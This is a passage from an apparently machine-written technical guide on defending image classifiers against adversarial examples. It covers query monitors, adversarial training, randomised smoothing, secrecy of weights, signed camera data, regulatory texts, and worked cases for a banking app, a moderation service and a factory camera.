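Newer monitors use a second kind of evidence to ease this trade-off. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes one that collects at least 15 similar uploads, then checks whether the classifier's probabilities for them follow a pattern over time. They usually do in an attack, because each query builds on earlier answers. The table shows the average results on ImageNet for five attacks hidden among ordinary pictures and stills from fixed cameras.

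| Monitor | Attack queries detected | Share of flagged queries that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Lee and colleagues also found a simple way to evade Blacklight by changing one pixel in each run enough to alter the hash. They report that their own monitor withstands Feng and colleagues' attack, but outsiders have had little time to test the monitor.

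None of these monitors can stop a single transferred FGSM picture. Chen and colleagues state that their approach cannot detect such attacks. The attacker uploads only the finished picture, so the service's history contains nothing similar unless the original is already there, perhaps because the attacker uploaded it first to check its label. Even then, one match is too few for a monitor that requires 15 or 50.

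### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training does address transferred pictures, because it changes how the classifier responds to them. At each training step, software attacks the current version of the network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used FGSM for this and gave clean and altered pictures equal weight:

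training loss = ½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on clean digits. However, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Tests with stronger attacks later showed that one-step training can produce a network that resists little except one-step attacks, as happened with the ImageNet network described earlier. This failure can also appear suddenly during training, when accuracy under strong attacks collapses while accuracy on clean pictures stays high, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, networks trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 74.7% at a budget of 2/255, 61.6% at 4/255 and 0% at a larger budget.

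One-step training remains attractive because FGSM roughly doubles the computation in each training step, while a ten-step attack multiplies it by about eleven. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that half the runs of a strong one-step method collapsed. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method, which used several times as much computation, did better in that comparison.

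#### The best results and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each dataset. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

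| Dataset | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network | Clean accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 20.95 points |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 12.2 points |

These were the leaderboard's best results in July 2026, but its newest entry dated from 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported a vision transformer that nearly matched the leaderboard's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 74.97%, and had a higher clean accuracy, 95.76%. Its training set included pictures generated by a diffusion model. In a test with a smaller transformer, replacing 90% of the real training pictures with generated ones raised robust accuracy under a 40-step attack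 from 56.9% to 73.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. An operator with few labelled pictures may therefore gain a lot from generating more, if they resemble the pictures the service receives.

The last column of the table overstates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have different designs and sometimes more training data. When Bunzel compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the defended networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

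Replacing the classifier is still hard to justify for a service that attackers rarely target. Suppose an operator gives up 8.5 points of clean accuracy to raise robust accuracy from zero to 62%. If 100 pictures in a million are attacks, the service loses about 85,000 correct answers on clean pictures and gains about 62 on attacked ones. The replacement is worthwhile only if a successful attack does almost 1,400 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The same calculation for a detector gave about 160, but that detector was tested only against static attacks, while the 62% was measured under a strong white-box attack.

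Defended networks resist transferred pictures much better than ordinary networks do. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, examples made on ordinary networks raised the average error of other ordinary networks from 6.0% to 77.4%. The average error of defended networks started higher, at 12.3%, but rose only to 21.3% with the most effective substitute network. An operator worried mainly about transferred pictures can therefore expect more protection from a defended network than its white-box scores indicate.

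### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for each uploaded picture. The service adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Zhang and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with the version that uses Gaussian noise and with the strongest known guarantee for it.

The guarantee works because a small change to a picture has little effect on a vote among very noisy copies. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of copies that get the winning label. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. If an attacker changes the picture by an L2 distance of d, the winning label's share is still at least

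Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The label keeps its majority while this is above one half, so no change smaller than the following radius can alter it:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. A change of 0.25 could reduce the winning share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority.

The service can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate, which limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest possible radius with σ at 0.25 and 99.9% confidence is about 0.38 for 100 copies and 0.62 for 1,000.

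The certificate guarantees that every picture within R of the upload would get the same label. If an attacker altered the original picture by less than R, the service therefore returns the label it would have given the original, though that label may be wrong. The guarantee covers every method of attack, including those not yet invented, but only for changes smaller than R.

As with the certified detector, these radii are small compared with FGSM perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of one grey level in every value, but not two. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, even a radius of 0.62 covers a change of less than half a grey level in every value. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify, and a σ of 0.25 is already about 64 grey levels.

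Zhang and colleagues say smoothing takes hundreds to thousands of runs of the network per picture, which is too slow for real-time use. With 1,000 copies of each picture, classifying a million pictures a day would take a billion runs a day. Smoothing therefore suits a small number of important decisions where speed doesn't matter and a guarantee against very small changes to the picture is useful.

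### Keeping weights and defences private

Keeping the weights private limits an attacker to transfer and query attacks. If the classifier is a fine-tuned public model, choosing a less common base model or retraining more of its layers strengthens this protection.

An operator can also return less detail. Lee and colleagues note that rounding the probabilities or adding noise to them easily disrupts attacks that rely on scores. Returning only a label goes further but doesn't stop the boundary attack, so the operator also needs to limit the number of uploads.

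The operator can decide separately whether to keep the defence secret. Fenaux and colleagues studied a simple case in which the only secret is whether the operator uses a defended network. The table shows the average error on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, an iterative attack designed to transfer between models.

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 58.2% | 30.0% |
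| Defended network | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Keeping the choice of network secret reduces the error by about a third of a percentage point. If the operator announces a defended network, the attacker chooses a defended substitute and the error is 36.4%. If the operator keeps the choice secret and randomly uses an ordinary network 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't always choose the matching substitute, and the error falls to 36.1%.

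Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped the attacker by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These calculations assume an attacker who reasons as well as the defender. Secrecy may help more against careless attackers, since one who wrongly assumes that the network is undefended causes an error of 30.0% instead of 36.4%. But an attacker who simply prepares for a defended network can cause the 36.4% error without being told about the defence. The table also shows that the defence matters much more than secrecy. If the attacker knows the operator's choice and picks the best substitute, the error is 58.2% for an ordinary network and 36.4% for a defended one.

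The study did not test the effect of keeping details secret, such as a detector's threshold or a filter's settings. Secrecy takes little effort and makes an attacker's work harder, but an operator should still choose defences that worked even when the attacker knew these details. Publishing that a defence exists, and how well it did in tests, probably gives an attacker little useful information.

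### Cameras, second sensors and people

A camera can sign each picture with a key stored inside it and include a counter, so the receiving computer detects altered pictures and old ones sent again. The survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. If software on the computer, rather than the camera, adds the signature after that point, it will sign the altered picture.

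A second sensor helps if the same attack can't fool both. A printed pattern may change how an object is classified from a camera image, but it doesn't change the object's weight or its distance from a laser. The rule for combining the sensors' outputs is just as important. If the system acts only when both sensors agree, an attacker has to fool both, but a fault in either can stop the system. If the system can act on either sensor alone, adding a second gives the attacker another target. Li, Zheng and colleagues list the fragility of combining sensors among the problems that researchers have overlooked.

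Human review works well against FGSM because a small perturbation doesn't hide what the picture shows. A moderator can still recognise a banned photograph that gets past a filter. Reviewers can find pictures that the detector missed through random samples, user complaints and extra checks on important decisions.

### What official texts ask for

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in March 2025, is voluntary guidance and doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy. It lists the three kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have proved most resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour. It notes that each reduces accuracy or increases computing time.

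Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. The Article does not specify a perturbation budget or a defence, so providers have to justify their choices, and a record of adaptive tests would be good evidence.

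The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Providers need to check which date now applies to their system.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the steps of attacks on AI systems, including crafting adversarial data and evading a model, and links them to countermeasures such as hardening the model, restricting queries, detecting adversarial inputs and using several kinds of sensor. It imposes no duties, but an operator can use it as a list of threats to consider. The operator can tell little from a listing about how well a countermeasure works.

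### A model inside a phone app

A banking app might compare a selfie with the customer's stored photograph and decide on the phone itself whether they match. The likely attacker is a fraudster who installs the app on their own phone, extracts the model and takes as long as they need to compute perturbations. Every customer's phone uses the same model weights, so a printed pattern that works on the fraudster's copy may also work on a stolen phone.

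The fraudster may not need an adversarial example, because someone who fully controls a phone can often change the app to report a match regardless of what the camera captures. The most valuable control is therefore to make the final decision on the bank's server, with a different model whose weights never leave it. The phone's model can still give quick feedback about blur or poor light. For large payments, a second proof of identity protects the account even if both models fail.

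Query monitoring can't detect attempts made on the phone, and randomised smoothing would drain the battery. Encrypting the model is cheap but only delays extraction. Adversarial training is worth testing on the server's model because a false match can be very costly, but the bank has to measure how many more genuine customers the retrained model would reject.

A perturbation made to fool the phone's model can still fool the server's, so the two should not be built from the same base model. A fraudster who has both the phone and the second proof of identity can also still get in. None of these controls is worth paying for if the app only identifies garden plants, because users who fool it harm only themselves.

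### A public moderation service built on an open base model

A moderation service has many more potential attackers, since anyone with an account can try to post a banned picture. Most will crop, blur or cover part of it. A few may download the open base model, use it to compute a perturbation, and upload the perturbed picture once. If they share a tool that does this, people with no technical skill can use it too.

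The operator can make attacks crafted on the base model less likely to transfer by retraining much of that model and keeping the new weights private. Replacing the classifier with an adversarially trained one would lower accuracy by several percentage points, which would mean many more wrong decisions across millions of uploads. It makes more sense to use an adversarially trained model as a second check on pictures that are starting to spread widely, because there are far fewer of them and a mistake about one does more harm.

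Query monitoring is useful against people who adjust a picture until it passes, but thousands of honest users may post versions of the same joke or news photograph, so a match between uploads is weak evidence of an attack. A run of slightly different versions from one user or a group of linked accounts, many of them rejected, is much stronger evidence. Slowing responses to those accounts is safer than banning them automatically. The service also has no reason to show users the classifier's probabilities, though they can always see whether a post appears.

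Reports from users are the best safeguard against a single transferred picture. People who see it can recognise what it shows, and moderators can then remove it and search for copies. However, some people will see the picture before moderators remove it, and if it is shared in a private group whose members want it, they may never report it.

### A fixed factory camera

A camera above a production line photographs each part, and a classifier rejects the faulty ones. Outsiders can't upload anything. The plausible attackers are an employee, a supplier who wants bad parts to pass, or an intruder on the factory's network. An intruder who can alter the pictures could replace each one with an old picture of a good part, which is easier than using FGSM.

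Signed pictures with a counter stop both methods if the camera itself does the signing. Locks on the camera and restricted network access are also worth their cost, since they protect against ordinary sabotage. A supplier can still print a pattern on the part itself, which signatures don't detect. A scale or mechanical gauge can catch some of these parts, depending on the fault.

The fixed view makes unusual pictures easier to notice. The background, lighting and position hardly change, so even a simple comparison with normal pictures can reveal a new pattern. The operator can also collect thousands of legitimate pictures to set the threshold. Query monitoring is unsuitable for this camera because every picture resembles the last. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Blacklight flagged all the highly similar sequences, including harmless ones. Their own monitor flagged no harmless sequences,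 but slow changes in daylight could create the kind of pattern over time that it uses to detect attacks.

Checking some of the accepted parts by hand gives protection that doesn't depend on the classifier. If inspectors check a random 1% and always recognise a fault, they have a 39% chance of finding at least one bad part if 50 got through, and a 95% chance if 300 did. A supplier who slips in only a few bad parts will therefore probably escape notice, and an employee who knows which parts the inspectors will choose may too. If one bad part could injure someone, the factory needs a separate test of every part.
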